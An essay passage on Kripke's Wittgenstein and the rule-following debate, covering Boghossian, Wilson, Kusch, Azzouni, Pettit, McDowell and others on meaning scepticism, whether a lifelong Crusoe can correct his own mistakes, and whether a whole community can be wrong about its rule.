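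This would affect every sentence, including "There are no facts about meaning". Hume's projective view of causes avoids the problem because he can contrast talk of causes with talk that does state facts. Kripke's Wittgenstein seems to have no fact-stating talk left to contrast with talk of meaning.

In 1989 Paul Boghossian argued that it is incoherent to claim that sentences about meaning don't state facts. The claim assumes that truth is a real property, one that those sentences aren't even candidates for having. But if no sentence about meaning states a fact, then, by the reasoning Wright describes, no sentence that calls another sentence true states a fact either. Truth would then not be a real property, which contradicts the assumption.

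One response is to deny that Kripke's Wittgenstein rejects all facts about meaning. George Wilson distinguishes two sceptical conclusions, as Ali Hossein Khani explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein: The Meaning Sceptic*. The "classical realist" wants a fact about a speaker that determines in advance how he should use a word and thereby explains why we may say that he means something by it. The basic conclusion is that there is no such fact. The radical conclusion is that nobody means anything, which follows from the basic one only if we assume that classical realism is right about what meaning would have to be. On Wilson's reading, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion and gives up classical realism, so he can still say it is a fact that Jones means addition.

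Kripke's text gives Wilson some support. Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein the redundancy theory of truth, which holds that to call a statement true is just to affirm it. On this theory, if Smith is entitled to say "Jones means addition", he is also entitled to say "It is a fact that Jones means addition". Martin Kusch also reads the solution as leaving room for facts about meaning. He defends it as an attack on truth conditions that are supposed to *explain* why a sentence means what it does. He argues that once we give up such explanations and look at our actual assertability conditions, we will find that they involve other people.

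If Wilson and Kusch are right, Boghossian's charge fails, because nobody has denied that there are facts about meaning in this ordinary sense. Their view differs from the reply that meaning is a basic fact about the girl. Defenders of that reply think that the fact guides her use of "+" and makes her answers right or wrong. On Wilson's reading, "It is a fact that she means addition" adds nothing to "She means addition", so it gives her nothing further to consult when she wants to check an answer.

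Miller disagrees with Wilson about where the account begins but reaches a similar conclusion. He compares the account with Blackburn's quasi-realism about ethics. A quasi-realist starts by treating "Torture is wrong" as expressing an attitude rather than describing a moral fact, then tries to explain why we are still entitled to call it true. On Miller's reading, "Jones means addition" begins as a way of accepting Jones into the community and expressing our trust in his answers. If the rest of the account succeeds, we may then call the sentence true without appealing to the fact the sceptic asked for.

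### What settles the assertability conditions?

Wright has another objection, which holds even if we may talk about facts of meaning. Kripke says that Smith may say "Jones means addition" when their answers agree. The sceptic can ask what made it true yesterday that Smith connected that sentence with these conditions and not with some bizarre variant, such as agreement before midnight and disagreement afterwards. Smith's past behaviour and thoughts are no more help than the girl's were. Wright concludes that anyone who accepts the sceptic's argument has no hope of limiting where it applies.

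Miller answers that this objection treats assertability conditions as if they were evidence for a truth condition. On his view, Smith doesn't have to connect the sentence "Jones means addition" with anything in his mind. Miller says that people assert this sentence when Jones answers as they do, and in saying so he is reporting what they are disposed to say, as an anthropologist might. This seems the right reply to Wright, since it doesn't require Smith to have grasped a rule about when to assert the sentence.

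But it means the account can start only from people's dispositions to make certain noises in certain circumstances. Miller himself regards this as its most pressing problem. A quasi-realist about ethics can use the idea that some moral attitudes are better justified than others to explain what it is for a moral claim to be true, but a quasi-realist about meaning can't assume any standard, because standards are what he has to explain. Miller says that such a quasi-realist seems to be trying "to conjure something out of nothing".

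Suppose that ten people are disposed to say 125 and Jones is disposed to say 115. If we add that the ten are disposed to frown at Jones and that he is disposed to cross out his answer, we have described more behaviour, but we haven't said why he should cross it out. Kripke's Wittgenstein would probably refuse to say, since he thinks that justifications come to an end and we then simply act as we do. If so, other people's checks supply a standard only in the sense that we treat them as supplying one. That may well be enough for the grocer and his customer, but it won't satisfy someone who hoped that other people could give Jones the justification he couldn't find in himself.

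Hossein Khani thinks the sceptical solution also loses something we ordinarily believe about meaning. We think Jones should answer 125 today because of what he has meant by "+" all along, but the solution compares his answer with other people's and doesn't connect it with his own past. Hossein Khani also doubts that the solution can distinguish speakers from parrots, since people can train and correct parrots too. The grocer's customer relies on him in ways that nobody relies on a parrot, which partly answers this worry, but Hossein Khani would say that she relies on the grocer because he already understands what she asks for.

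His complaint about the past is especially important for an agent that asks whether it is still applying its rule as it did before. If an examiner's colleagues tell her in June that her marks agree with theirs, she can conclude that she hasn't drifted since May only if she also knows that she agreed with them in May and that their marking hasn't changed. Both are reasonable to believe about most groups of examiners, but agreement in June doesn't establish either.

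Wright thinks we don't need the sceptical solution, because the sceptic demands the wrong kind of justification. A sceptic could ask how I know that I saw rain yesterday, but let me cite only damp ground, newspaper reports and my present impressions, not my memory of seeing it. He could easily show that all of this evidence is compatible with my not having seen any rain, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody ever sees anything. Wright suggests that Jones can likewise remember what he intended to do with "+" without inferring it from anything else. His intention can also cover cases he has never thought about, just as a landowner can intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses without thinking of each possible trespasser in advance. Wright admits that this ordinary idea of intention might be incoherent, but he thinks the sceptic has given us no reason to believe that it is.

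### A sceptical solution without a community

Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, largely accepts Kripke's case against dispositions but denies that it requires an appeal to the community. He thinks philosophers have found a social solution inevitable partly because Kripke's main example is adding numbers on paper, where only another person seems able to show Jones that he is wrong. But people also use numbers to count things, and if Crusoe needs six coconuts and climbs a tree with only four, he will go hungry whether or not anyone corrects him.

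Azzouni imagines a Crusoe whose words mean exactly what he is disposed to apply them to. He can't misapply a word, so he has no distinction between seeming right and being right. Azzouni argues that this wouldn't matter in a sufficiently convenient world. If all coconuts were exactly alike, and Crusoe could always tell them from everything else and never miscounted, his language would be useful to him even though it had no place for mistakes.

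He then makes the case a little more realistic with a second Crusoe, who applies "coconut" only to coconuts when rested but also to some squirrels when tired. This Crusoe soon discovers that some of the things he calls coconuts when tired try to bite him. He can't say that he gets the facts wrong when tired, because by his tired use of the word the squirrels *are* coconuts. But he can notice that he does better when he relies on his rested dispositions, and decide to trust those. Whether he does better is an objective matter, although it depends on what he wants.

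Azzouni makes the same point about counting by adding a trader, Friday. If Crusoe counts by a quus-like rule, he may believe that his fifty-seven coconuts are only five and happily trade them for Friday's five sardines. Friday can exploit him repeatedly. In Kripke's example, the customer can tell that the grocer is adding strangely because she expects a different answer, but Crusoe's losses would matter even if Friday never told him that he had counted wrongly. Azzouni concludes that a sceptical solution needn't prefer the community's standards to the individual's, or replace truth conditions with assertability conditions.

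This is a serious alternative to Kripke's solution, because hunger and squirrel bites are not up to Crusoe and can surprise him even when he is confident. Kripke's defender could reply that Crusoe has to rely on his own judgement to remember which disposition got him into trouble and to recognise when he has it again. That is true, but Jones also relies on his own judgement when he listens to Smith.

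However, success doesn't quite measure whether Crusoe is still using a word in the same way. Azzouni notes that a count may be right in that it gets Crusoe the coconuts he needs, but this doesn't make it agree with what he earlier meant by counting. Suppose that over several years Crusoe gradually starts to call limes "lemons", and that both keep him equally healthy. His use of the word has changed, but his meals give him no sign of it. A neighbour who remembered how he used to speak could tell him. Without one, he would have to find the change some other way, perhaps by comparing today's fruit with one he had preserved and labelled years before.

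## Could a person isolated from birth correct her own mistakes?

Azzouni's Crusoe can check himself against squirrel bites or an old, labelled fruit, and Defoe's Crusoe could presumably do the same. Philosophers disagree about whether a Crusoe isolated from birth could. Some think that nothing he did would count as correcting a mistake, even if it looked that way to an observer. Others think they can describe cases in which we could understand what he was doing only as correcting a mistake.

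### Six kinds of dependence on other people

The community view has stronger and weaker versions. In *Normativity and Community*, Kusch develops Colin McGinn's classification into six claims about when someone follows a rule.

| Claim | When someone follows a rule | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest present-tense | Only if she now takes part in a group whose other members follow the very same rule | Kusch, David Bloor |
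| Strong present-tense | Only if she now takes part in a group whose other members follow some rule, not necessarily hers | Kusch names nobody |
| Past-tense | Only if she has at some time taken part in a group whose other members followed that rule or another | Norman Malcolm, Meredith Williams |
| Moderate | If and only if members of an existing group, which need not be hers, judge parts of her behaviour to be like their own when they follow the very same rule | Kripke, in his remark about Crusoe |
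| Weak | If and only if we can imagine a community whose members follow that rule | Christopher Peacocke |
| Weakest (individualist) | If and only if members of an existing group, which need not be hers, judge aspects of her behaviour to be like aspects of their own when they follow some rule or other | Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker |

Malcolm and Williams can allow that Defoe's Crusoe went on following rules, but not that someone isolated from birth ever did. Bloor and Kusch require other people to be following the same rule, not merely to be present. In *Meaning and Practice*, Verheggen similarly distinguishes the claim that linguistic practices must be social from the claim that speakers must mean by their words what their community means.

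Peacocke would count a permanently isolated islander as a rule-follower if he responded to new cases as the members of some conceivable community would. Baker and Hacker object that this condition restricts nothing, because we can imagine a community that shares almost any pattern of behaviour, including one whose members all quadd.

Kusch thinks Kripke's remark is incoherent. Kripke would apply our ordinary tests to Crusoe, but we check whether a colleague is following a rule by talking to her and expecting her to explain herself, which we can't do with someone we only watch through a telescope. Baker and Hacker instead ask why Crusoe's rules should be the same as ours, since he might invent new games.

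Kusch's wording makes even the individualist position depend on what some group judges, which doesn't seem to be what Baker and Hacker mean. They say that Crusoe's rule must be evident in what he does. We would have to watch him to find out that he was following it, but presumably he would be following it even if nobody watched.

### Creating a single rule-follower

Colin McGinn asks us to imagine creating rule-followers as a god might. If the community view is right, nothing we put into the first person gives her concepts until we create others. McGinn asks how creating them could "wreak such a momentous change" in her.

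Kusch replies that this only restates the disagreement, because anyone who thinks that following a rule is a relation to other people will deny that even God could create a lone rule-follower. Some descriptions do depend on other people in this way. God couldn't create an aunt without creating anybody else, and a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child, without any change in herself. But being an aunt doesn't enable her to do anything, whereas following the rule for addition is supposed to be something a girl can do and a parrot can't. It would be odd if the girl gained an ability merely because other people came into existence. A communitarian can answer that these people would have to teach her, which would change her.

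That answer suits Malcolm and Williams better than Kusch. McGinn also imagines that everyone else dies while you sleep, and he thinks you could wake up still able to follow rules. Malcolm and Williams can agree, but Kusch can't. He would have to say that the last examiner on earth no longer follows her mark scheme, even though she reads the same scripts in the same way and gives them the same marks as she would have the day before. He regards McGinn's example too as a restatement of individualism, which makes his position consistent but no easier to believe.

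Kusch gives a separate argument that a person alone could not misapply her own rule. He and his wife have a rule that they go running in the morning. When they adopted it, they hadn't thought about hangovers, visiting relatives or broadcasts of the Olympics from Australia. Kusch argues that if he decided such cases alone, each decision would settle what his rule was, so he could never apply it wrongly. He concludes that he can be wrong only if other people may refuse to accept what he allows himself.

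This argument is persuasive when he has a hangover, but less so on a dry Tuesday when he is well and has nothing else to do. If he stays in bed and then decides that the rule never covered Tuesdays, most of us would say that he has broken his rule and made an excuse. Kusch needs to give a reason to think that a solitary person can't break a rule and excuse it in this way, beyond the fact that nobody is there to complain.

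McGinn also argues that somebody must have been the first to follow any given rule. Kusch answers that whoever invented rugby couldn't have followed its rules alone. This is true, but thirty players could have started following them together, so patience, a card game for one, is a better example for an individualist. The inventor of patience could surely play it before she taught it to anyone. She had presumably learned other card games first, so the example works against Kusch but not against Malcolm.

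### The fourth dot

Individualists rely most on examples in which a lifelong Crusoe seems to notice and correct his own mistakes. Baker and Hacker's Crusoe decorates the walls of his house by repeatedly copying a pattern of a dash and three dots. When he notices four dots in a row, he shows annoyance with himself, erases one, and perhaps compares the marks on either side with his master-pattern. Baker and Hacker allow that he may overlook other mistakes. They think his behaviour shows that he is following a rule and what he counts as following it.

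Meredith Williams, whom Kusch quotes with approval, replies that we can't tell whether Crusoe has corrected a mistake. He might have modified the rule, given up one game for another or made an exception that the rule permits. Perhaps the pattern required four dots at that point, and what we took for annoyance was rebellion. She thinks we see a correction only because we would continue the pattern with three dots ourselves.

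But suppose that over the next month Crusoe finds six more groups of four dots, reduces each to three, and never adds a dot to a group of three. Even if he was rebelling against a four-dot rule the first time, he has apparently kept to the new rule since, and the later erasures look like corrections. Williams could think of a stranger rule that fits the whole month, but she could do the same for a decorator in Paris with a foreman and a printed design. This part of her objection is therefore Kripke's paradox and has little to do with Crusoe's isolation. If she answers that the foreman's reaction settles which rule the decorator is following, she needs Kripke's solution as well as his paradox.

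Williams also asks whether Crusoe himself would regard his behaviour as constrained by anything except his own whim. This is a better question, because a correction and a change of rule can look exactly alike. Blackburn points out in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that it is legitimate to decide that yesterday's rule wasn't the best and consciously adopt another. Whether Crusoe is doing this or correcting a slip depends on whether he was trying to keep to the old pattern when he picked up his cloth.

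We would expect Crusoe to know whether he was trying to correct a mistake or had changed his mind. *The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* argues that someone who was repeatedly wrong about her own intentions would hardly count as an intelligible agent, so following rules presupposes at least minimal knowledge of one's own intentions. It claims that one of the most popular arguments for the community view overlooks this. If so, Crusoe can tell a correction from a change of mind without other people. But this self-knowledge covers only what he intends now, and he may have read the pattern differently last year.

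Communitarians deny that he has any such intention to know about. In a 1954 letter that Munz quotes, Rhees considers the objection that Ayer's Crusoe might show all the signs of having made a mistake. Rhees answers that if these "signs of dissatisfaction" are all there is to being wrong, then Crusoe is right whenever he remains serenely convinced that he is. He adds that Crusoe can't give himself a rule by making a drawing, because there would still be no difference between his being sure that he was following it and his following it.

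The master-pattern seems to provide that difference. Suppose there is a group of four dots behind Crusoe's bed, where he never looks again. He is convinced that the whole wall matches, but it doesn't. If he scratched an extra dot into the master-pattern whenever he found one on the wall, he would be like Wittgenstein's man who sets the hands of a clock by what strikes him as right. Instead, he alters the wall to match the master-pattern, so he defers to something that doesn't depend on his present impression.

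Rhees might say that we are assuming Crusoe copies dot for dot, and that the drawing doesn't determine which differences matter. Suppose his dashes get longer over the years until each is the length of his arm. This isn't a mistake if he never cared how long they were. If he did care at the start, he may have drifted, and he could find out by holding the master-pattern against the wall. But if it was never settled whether length mattered, there may be no mistake to find. The objection limits which mistakes Crusoe can make, but it doesn't show that he can't make any.

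Rhees had another reason for caution. In a letter to Elizabeth Anscombe, also in Munz, he imagines a rule of translation that turns the designs on a wallpaper into mathematical proofs. Such a rule wouldn't show that the wallpaper's designers were doing mathematics. Crusoe's pattern is the letter B in Morse code, and a fourth dot turns it into the figure 6, so a telegraphist might say that Crusoe had corrected a 6 to a B. But that would be only the telegraphist's reading, because Crusoe has never heard of letters or figures. To correct the dot, he needs only to be trying to make one set of marks match another.

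### The Rubik's cube

In another example, which several philosophers credit to Michael Dummett, a Rubik's cube washes up on the island and a lifelong Crusoe learns to solve it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so he couldn't solve it repeatedly by luck. He must have a method, such as a series of turns he uses when only the last corner is left, and individualists conclude that he is following rules.

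Simon Blackburn thinks it is easy to imagine meeting such a person. Lillegard, in *How Private Must an Objectionably Private Language Be?*, thinks it seems easy only because we forget that this Crusoe has never met anyone. He asks where Crusoe would get the idea of a solution, or of one thing counting as another. Crusoe might fiddle with the cube for years, make marks in the sand and come to prefer certain arrangements. But liking an arrangement doesn't make it correct, and if he likes a different one a moment later, he can say only that it now pleases him.

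Kusch agrees, and compares Crusoe's marks in the sand with the odour marks that ants leave in a forest to find their way back to food. The marks guide the ants, but we don't suppose ants have any notion of a correct route. To treat Crusoe as a rule-follower, we would have to believe that he himself has concepts like "correct" and "incorrect". People acquire these concepts by being trained and by arguing with others, but Crusoe has never been trained or argued with anyone.

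Lillegard is surely right that Crusoe wouldn't know what the makers of the cube count as a solution. He distinguishes two kinds of rule. Constitutive rules create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess create castling. Rules "in the summary sense" record what has worked, as when a cook learns to soak beans overnight. Lillegard denies that Crusoe could have constitutive rules, but he doesn't deny that Crusoe could judge something incorrect because it didn't conform to something like a summary rule. This concession is important because Crusoe could have a series of eight turns that puts the last corner where he likes it. If the corner ended up somewhere else, he could conclude that he had turned the wrong face. He would then be checking whether he had done what he usually does, which is very close to checking whether he is applying his rule as before.

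Kusch does not concede even this, and applies his argument about running to anyone who solves a cube alone, including himself. He imagines a cube on a table whose three visible faces are each a single colour. When he turns it round, he sees that some of the other faces are mixed. This looks like a simple case of seeming right without being right, but Kusch replies that he still has to decide what his rule is, such as whether to allow himself a hundred moves or only sixty-five, and whether to aim for plain faces or a pattern. None of these decisions changes the colour of a square at the back, however. If he wanted six plain faces and thought he had them, he was wrong, and settling for a pattern now would change his aim.

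### The islander and the red pots

Grant Gillett's example is the closest to drift. A child he calls Robinson junior grows up alone on an island and makes pots. He finds that the juice of a certain berry turns a lasting red when heated, so he marks his pots of dried fruit with it and puts other marks on other pots. One day something in his brain changes and he no longer sees red properly. He passes over the red pots and "thinks" that he has used up his dried fruit. Gillett uses the quotation marks because nobody has yet shown that the child has thoughts. Robinson junior then finds that he still has some fruit. He may later bleed an animal and discover from the look of the blood that the way he tells things apart has changed. Gillett concludes that the child can tell the difference between what seems right and what is right without anyone's help.

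Kusch objects that disappointment over the fruit doesn't give Robinson junior an idea of correctness. In the case of the blood, he would have to reason that it has always been the colour of the fruit pots, that both now look different, and that his own eyes must therefore be at fault. Kusch says that anyone who can reason like that must already have the concept of correctness and can't be acquiring it from this experience.

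Rhees had made a related point about a simpler case. Ayer's Crusoe calls an edible kind of bird "ba", and one day he says "ba" when he sees an inedible bird, and kills it. According to Rhees, this isn't a mistake about the meaning of a word, because Crusoe could have killed the wrong bird without using words, as a fox can.

Kusch and Rhees are right that a failed expectation isn't enough to show that a rule was misapplied. A dog that waits by the door for a walk and doesn't get one is disappointed, but it hasn't misapplied anything. Robinson junior's case differs from those of the dog and the birds because he made the marks himself to sort his pots by, and he couldn't have made this mistake without them.

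What he does next also matters. If he just picks more fruit, we have no reason to think he has noticed anything except that he is hungry. But suppose he looks at the blood, opens several pots and from then on marks the fruit pots with a notch he can feel with his thumb. He is then treating the failure as a fault in his sorting rather than bad luck, and fixing it. It is hard to say what more he would have to do, besides calling it a mistake, to count as correcting one.

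Kusch could still say that Robinson junior lacks the concept, and so only behaves as if he were correcting mistakes. The dispute is then mostly about how anyone acquires the concept. Kusch's own objection implies that somebody who had it could check his eyes against the blood. A castaway who learned to talk about mistakes as a child could therefore discover this change without help, unless we also accept Kusch's strongest requirement.

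The test works only if the blood and the pots look different from how he remembers them. If the blood changed so slowly that his memory of it changed too, he would notice nothing odd. He might also go on finding his fruit, since the pots would still look the way he expected fruit pots to look.

### Can a past self answer back?

The Crusoes in these examples compare what they are doing with something they did earlier. Blackburn argues that this is no worse than comparing oneself with other people. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes a person's answer today faithful to the rule she adopted yesterday, but we can also ask what makes one person's answer faithful to the rule that another person follows. Blackburn says the members of a community are related to each other as the momentary stages of one person are. If they can reply to the sceptic by regarding one another as grasping the same rule, "the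 individual just borrows the trick" and regards herself as following the same rule as her earlier self. Paul Gerrans extends the idea to imagined selves. A person can simulate what she would do in various circumstances and treat each of these possible selves as another individual.

Esfeld replies to Blackburn and Gerrans that a past self can't answer back. He says a person alone always privileges her present disposition, and simulating other selves doesn't help because she supplies both sides of the conversation. Kusch adds that he has no idea how he would browbeat his past or future selves. His family, by contrast, can surprise him with an argument or browbeat him into giving way, and he can't end the discussion whenever he likes.

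Lillegard thinks it doesn't even make sense for the stages of a person to correct one another. In his view, a woman can correct herself only by using the standards of her community. He compares correcting oneself without such standards to Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, hitting his own bottom, which couldn't count as punishment. In the novel Sancho soon starts whipping the trees instead, so he also illustrates Kusch's point about control. But Lillegard admits that Wittgenstein may disagree with him. In §243 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that a human being can give himself orders and obey them, and can blame and punish himself. Hacker denies that such acts depend on doing the same things with other people. Lillegard cites David Pears's suggestion that the people in that passage who speak only in monologue may share a language because they have overheard one another.

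Kusch's remarks about browbeating seem partly beside the point. If the teacher shouts at Wittgenstein's pupil until he writes 1002 instead of 1004, the shouting explains why he gives in, but not why 1004 was wrong. Feedback matters because it can come from a judgement that hasn't changed along with one's own. A written record can preserve such a judgement.

Suppose that on 1 May an examiner writes herself an instruction to give two marks out of five for a right answer without working. In June she feels inclined to give such an answer four. Her memory might well match her inclination, because both could have shifted together, but the written instruction hasn't changed. She can't explain her reasons to her earlier self, but the instruction can still contradict her, and if she follows it, she acts against her present disposition. So Esfeld is wrong to say that her present disposition always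 has the privileged position. She is free to tear up the instruction, but examiners with colleagues sometimes ignore those colleagues too.

Esfeld's answer is stronger when the examiner meets a case she hadn't foreseen. A candidate gives the right answer with a diagram and no written steps, and she has to decide whether a diagram counts as working. If a colleague had helped her write the instruction, he could tell her that she had misunderstood it. The paper looks the same to her whichever way she reads it, much as the exercise book does to Wittgenstein's pupil. She could have added a line about diagrams in May, but she couldn't have covered every case. But if nobody thought about diagrams in May, her colleague can't tell her what the instruction meant for them either. He can only say what he thinks, and the two of them would be making a new decision.

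A dated instruction is less useful to a lifelong Crusoe because it consists of words, and whether he could have words is part of the dispute. He would have to rely on samples, such as a master-pattern, a preserved fruit or a notch. These can also conflict with his judgment, but they are even less help with an unfamiliar case, because he can't leave himself an explanation with them.

### How creatures might begin to follow rules

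Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, asks how creatures that followed no rules could have come to follow them. He focuses mainly on basic rules, the ones we follow without a definition, as when we judge that something is a game or a tool. On his account, following such a rule means consciously trying to track a property while knowing that one may miss it. He imagines "humanoids", who are like us except that they don't yet follow rules, and argues that three ordinary practices would very likely lead them to start.

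Experience first makes the humanoids sensitive to patterns, as training makes a pigeon peck at triangular doors. The pigeon responds to one triangular door after another, but it can't think about triangularity or try to identify it correctly. The humanoids also act together. To hunt a kind of animal together, they must each be able to think about that kind and assume that the others can too. It helps if they have a name for it, such as Pettit's "tigroo".

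This still isn't enough, because two humanoids may disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo and just walk away. Each would be using the word whenever his own sensitivity prompted him to, and that same prompting would determine whether the animal was a tigroo, so he couldn't go wrong.

According to Pettit, teaching changes this. People who teach and learn from one another have to assume that they are tracking the same pattern and that most of them can do so. When two of them disagree, they can no longer ignore it, because one of them must have missed something. Perhaps he was too far away, or his eyesight is poor. The natural way to find out who is wrong is to see what most other people say. In time they learn which conditions lead them astray, and can then recognise these without asking others. Each can now think, "This looks like a tigroo to me, but I may be wrong."

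Pettit offers this partly in reply to Alexander Miller, who worries that Pettit's account presupposes rule-following. A teacher who corrects a pupil does seem to have a rule in mind already. Pettit answers that the humanoids needn't have thought about a shared pattern, as long as they are disposed to act as if there were one.

The account explains how other people could be important, but it doesn't show that they are indispensable. In a footnote, Pettit grants that a lone humanoid might in principle notice that its responses vary, identify what obstructs them, and try to track the property that shows up when nothing obstructs them. He thinks this is conceivable but "hardly robustly likely". Azzouni's Crusoe, who learns not to trust his judgements about coconuts when he is tired, fits this description, and so does Robinson junior if he really tests his eyes.

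Pettit's explanation of why two humanoids stop walking away from disagreements may also apply to one person over time. Robinson junior marks his pots in autumn so that he can find the fruit in winter. He needs the mark to pick out the same pots in both seasons if he is to eat, so he has as much reason as a teacher and pupil to treat a mismatch as a mistake, though only he could have made it.

He is still less able than Pettit's humanoids to find out what went wrong. By comparing one day with another, he can discover that he sorts badly at dusk or when he has a fever. He would find it much harder to discover that he has been colour-blind all his life, since his judgements on good days and bad days would agree. A neighbour could quickly show him this. But lifelong colour-blindness isn't drift, so an agent that checks only whether it has changed might not need a neighbour.

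### A lone speaker as a marginal case

*The community view revisited* (2007) explains that John Canfield holds language to be essentially communal, but also holds that we can conceive of a Crusoe who speaks or follows rules though he has been alone since birth. He thinks Wittgenstein believed both. On this proposal, a lone speaker is a marginal case, which we understand by its likeness to the normal one. Canfield therefore rejects an assumption that both sides in this dispute tend to make, that if language is essentially social, a lifelong Crusoe can't have one.

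Chess helps show how this could be true. It is a game for two, and we couldn't explain checkmate without mentioning an opponent. But one person can play both sides, and we call that chess because it is so much like the ordinary game. If nobody had ever played against anyone else, we might not know what to call playing alone.

Some of Wittgenstein's own remarks fit this reading. In lecture notes that Munz quotes, he says we would call something a game that a person plays with himself if it resembled a public game. He mentions Crusoe's diary in the same passage, and adds that a private sewing machine must deserve the name because it resembles other sewing machines, not because it is private. Rhees only once heard him discuss a man who had always been alone. As Rhees remembered it, Wittgenstein said that if such a man made noises regularly connected with what he was doing, we might be unsure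 what to call this, but "it would clearly have certain analogies with language". This remark leaves the question open, though Rhees himself went on to answer no.

Leslie Stevenson, whom Kusch quotes, gives a reason not to expect a firmer answer. Nobody has ever met a person isolated from birth who could speak, so we have never had to decide how to describe one, and our concepts of meaning and rule-following needn't have any "built-in guidance" for the case. Kusch is somewhat sympathetic but thinks we can still ask how central other people are to our idea of a rule.

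*The community view revisited* objects that Canfield can reconcile his two claims only by removing their theoretical content, which leaves him unable to say anything illuminating about the nature of language. This is a fair challenge, because if "essentially communal" doesn't exclude anybody, it is hard to see what the phrase adds. Canfield could perhaps reply that it identifies the cases we have to understand first. We learn what a correction is from cases in which one person corrects another, and we can then recognise one when Crusoe rubs out his fourth dot.

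## Can a whole community be wrong about its own rule?

Philosophers who deny that Crusoe can correct himself usually think a group can correct its members, because each member has to take account of what the others say. John McDowell asks what could correct the group as a whole.

Suppose ten examiners agree in June that a diagram counts as working. If one of them forgets, the other nine can correct her. But if we ask whether all ten are applying the mark scheme correctly, they can answer only that it seems so to all of them. McDowell (1984) compares them to the diarist. The answers a group approves will be the ones that seem to the group to fit its rule, so one would like to say that "whatever is going to seem right to us is right". Wittgenstein concluded that we can't talk about "correct" in the diarist's case, and McDowell thinks the same follows for the group.

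Blackburn argued from successive selves that one person has whatever a community has. McDowell also compares the two, but he concludes that the community lacks whatever the person lacks. He isn't defending Crusoe, though, since he also thinks that understanding depends on customs and training. As Marie McGinn explains, he objects to the idea that people's inclinations determine what counts as correct in a new case. He thinks this idea leaves no room for meaning anything at all and conflicts with the common-sense view that how our concepts apply doesn't depend on whether we approve.

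McDowell complains that if a community has nothing but its members' inclinations to go by, its members can be out of step with one another but never wrong. A recruit who steps off with his right foot while the rest of the platoon steps off with the left has made a mistake if the sergeant ordered the left foot. If nobody ordered anything, he is merely out of step.

Donna Summerfield, in *Philosophical investigations 201* (1990), accepts half of the parallel between a community and an isolated person. She grants that how all or most of us go on will not differ from how we ought to go on. But she holds that each of us can still think she is right when she is wrong, which a person in isolation can't do. Summerfield suspects that the objection treats the community as one very large individual, to whom a single way of going on seems correct.

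This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a community is no better off than the diarist. If one examiner adds up a candidate's marks as 61 and the others get 71, they can tell her so, and she will probably find the ten she forgot to carry. But the reply gives no standard for judging the majority. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, with an error at the 528th. People copied his digits for about seventy years, until D. F. Ferguson recalculated them in the 1940s. Judged by what everyone else accepted, Ferguson was wrong when he first got a different digit.

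Summerfield could answer that the others had only copied the digits and would side with Ferguson once they did the calculation. No doubt they would, but then the standard becomes what other people would say after checking properly, rather than what they actually say. We then need to know what makes a check proper.

Christopher Peacocke noticed a related difficulty. If other people's use of a word determines what it means, it isn't clear how anyone could try to revise those people's judgements without changing the meaning. In some cases the difficulty seems real. When zoologists told sailors that a whale isn't a fish, it was hard to say whether the sailors had been misapplying their word or using a different one. The difficulty is much less plausible in Ferguson's case, because he obviously wasn't proposing a new meaning for "π".

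### A cow on a dark night

Paul Boghossian objects in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that people often make the same mistake. A woman crossing a field on a dark night sees a cow that looks like a horse, and says "horse". On the simple dispositional account she is right, like the boy who never carries. Appealing to what the whole community is disposed to say doesn't avoid this result, because her neighbours would also say "horse" if they stood where she is standing. The community has the same mixture of good and bad dispositions that she has, and we still need a way to separate them.

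Adding more judges helps only with mistakes that differ from one judge to the next. Suppose ten examiners each misread one script in twenty, independently of one another. A majority of them will misread the same script only about three times in a million. But if a blurred 3 in the question looks like an 8, all ten will make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't correct it.

Adding more people doesn't solve Kripke's problem about finitude either. If eight billion people each worked out a different sum every second for eighty years, they would get through only about a fifth of the sums of two numbers with ten digits or fewer.

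In daylight, the woman and her neighbours would all take back the word "horse" for the cow. Perhaps the correct application is therefore the one they would agree on in good conditions, which is much how Pettit's humanoids settle their disagreements about tigroos. But we would have to say which conditions are good without just choosing those in which people call horses "horses". We do treat daylight as decisive, but that is one more disposition, as Guardo's problem showed for a single speaker, and a community could have had the opposite one.

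People can also share a mistake when conditions are good. Even in good light, two lines of equal length look unequal to most people if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. People discover the mistake by measuring the lines, because most other people who looked would get the same wrong answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Verheggen's argument that a thinker must be aware that she could be mistaken, and that only linguistic interaction with another person and with features of the world can ground this awareness. Verheggen develops the argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea of triangulation, in which two people respond to each other and to something they both encounter. On this view, two neighbours who agree that an animal is a horse could both be wrong, because it may be a cow.

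The moo shows they are wrong only if "horse" already excludes animals that moo. Verheggen accepts this, because she doesn't claim to derive standards of correctness from anything more basic. She thinks we can say what having a standard requires, but can't explain it to someone who has none. On her view, both neighbours can therefore be wrong, though she doesn't give Kripke's sceptic the kind of fact he wanted.

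James Shaw's view, which the encyclopedia also describes, allows more directly for the whole community to be wrong. He holds that we mean addition because it continues our clearly good uses of "+" more regularly and uniformly than quaddition does. Unlike Lewis, he relies on our ordinary notions of regularity and uniformity, not on a theory of natural properties. If he is right and we all began tomorrow to answer 5 whenever a number had more than thirty digits, we would be getting those sums wrong even if nobody ever noticed. A defender of the communal view will ask why what seems regular to us should decide which answers are correct if our agreement doesn't.

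### What agreement makes possible

In §§241–242 of the *Investigations*, an opponent asks Wittgenstein whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He replies that it is what people *say* that is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in form of life, not in opinions. He adds that to communicate, people must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. He says this seems to abolish logic but doesn't.

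He explains this by comparing it to measurement. Describing a method of measuring is different from stating a result, but what we call "measuring" depends partly on a certain constancy in the results. Suppose twenty people hold the same tape against a door and get heights anywhere from one metre to five. We would wonder whether they were measuring at all, rather than conclude that most of them had missed the door's true height. If they all get between 198 and 200 centimetres, one of them can say that the door is 199 centimetres high, and her claim is about the door, not about the twenty people. All of them could still be wrong, because the tape may have stretched.

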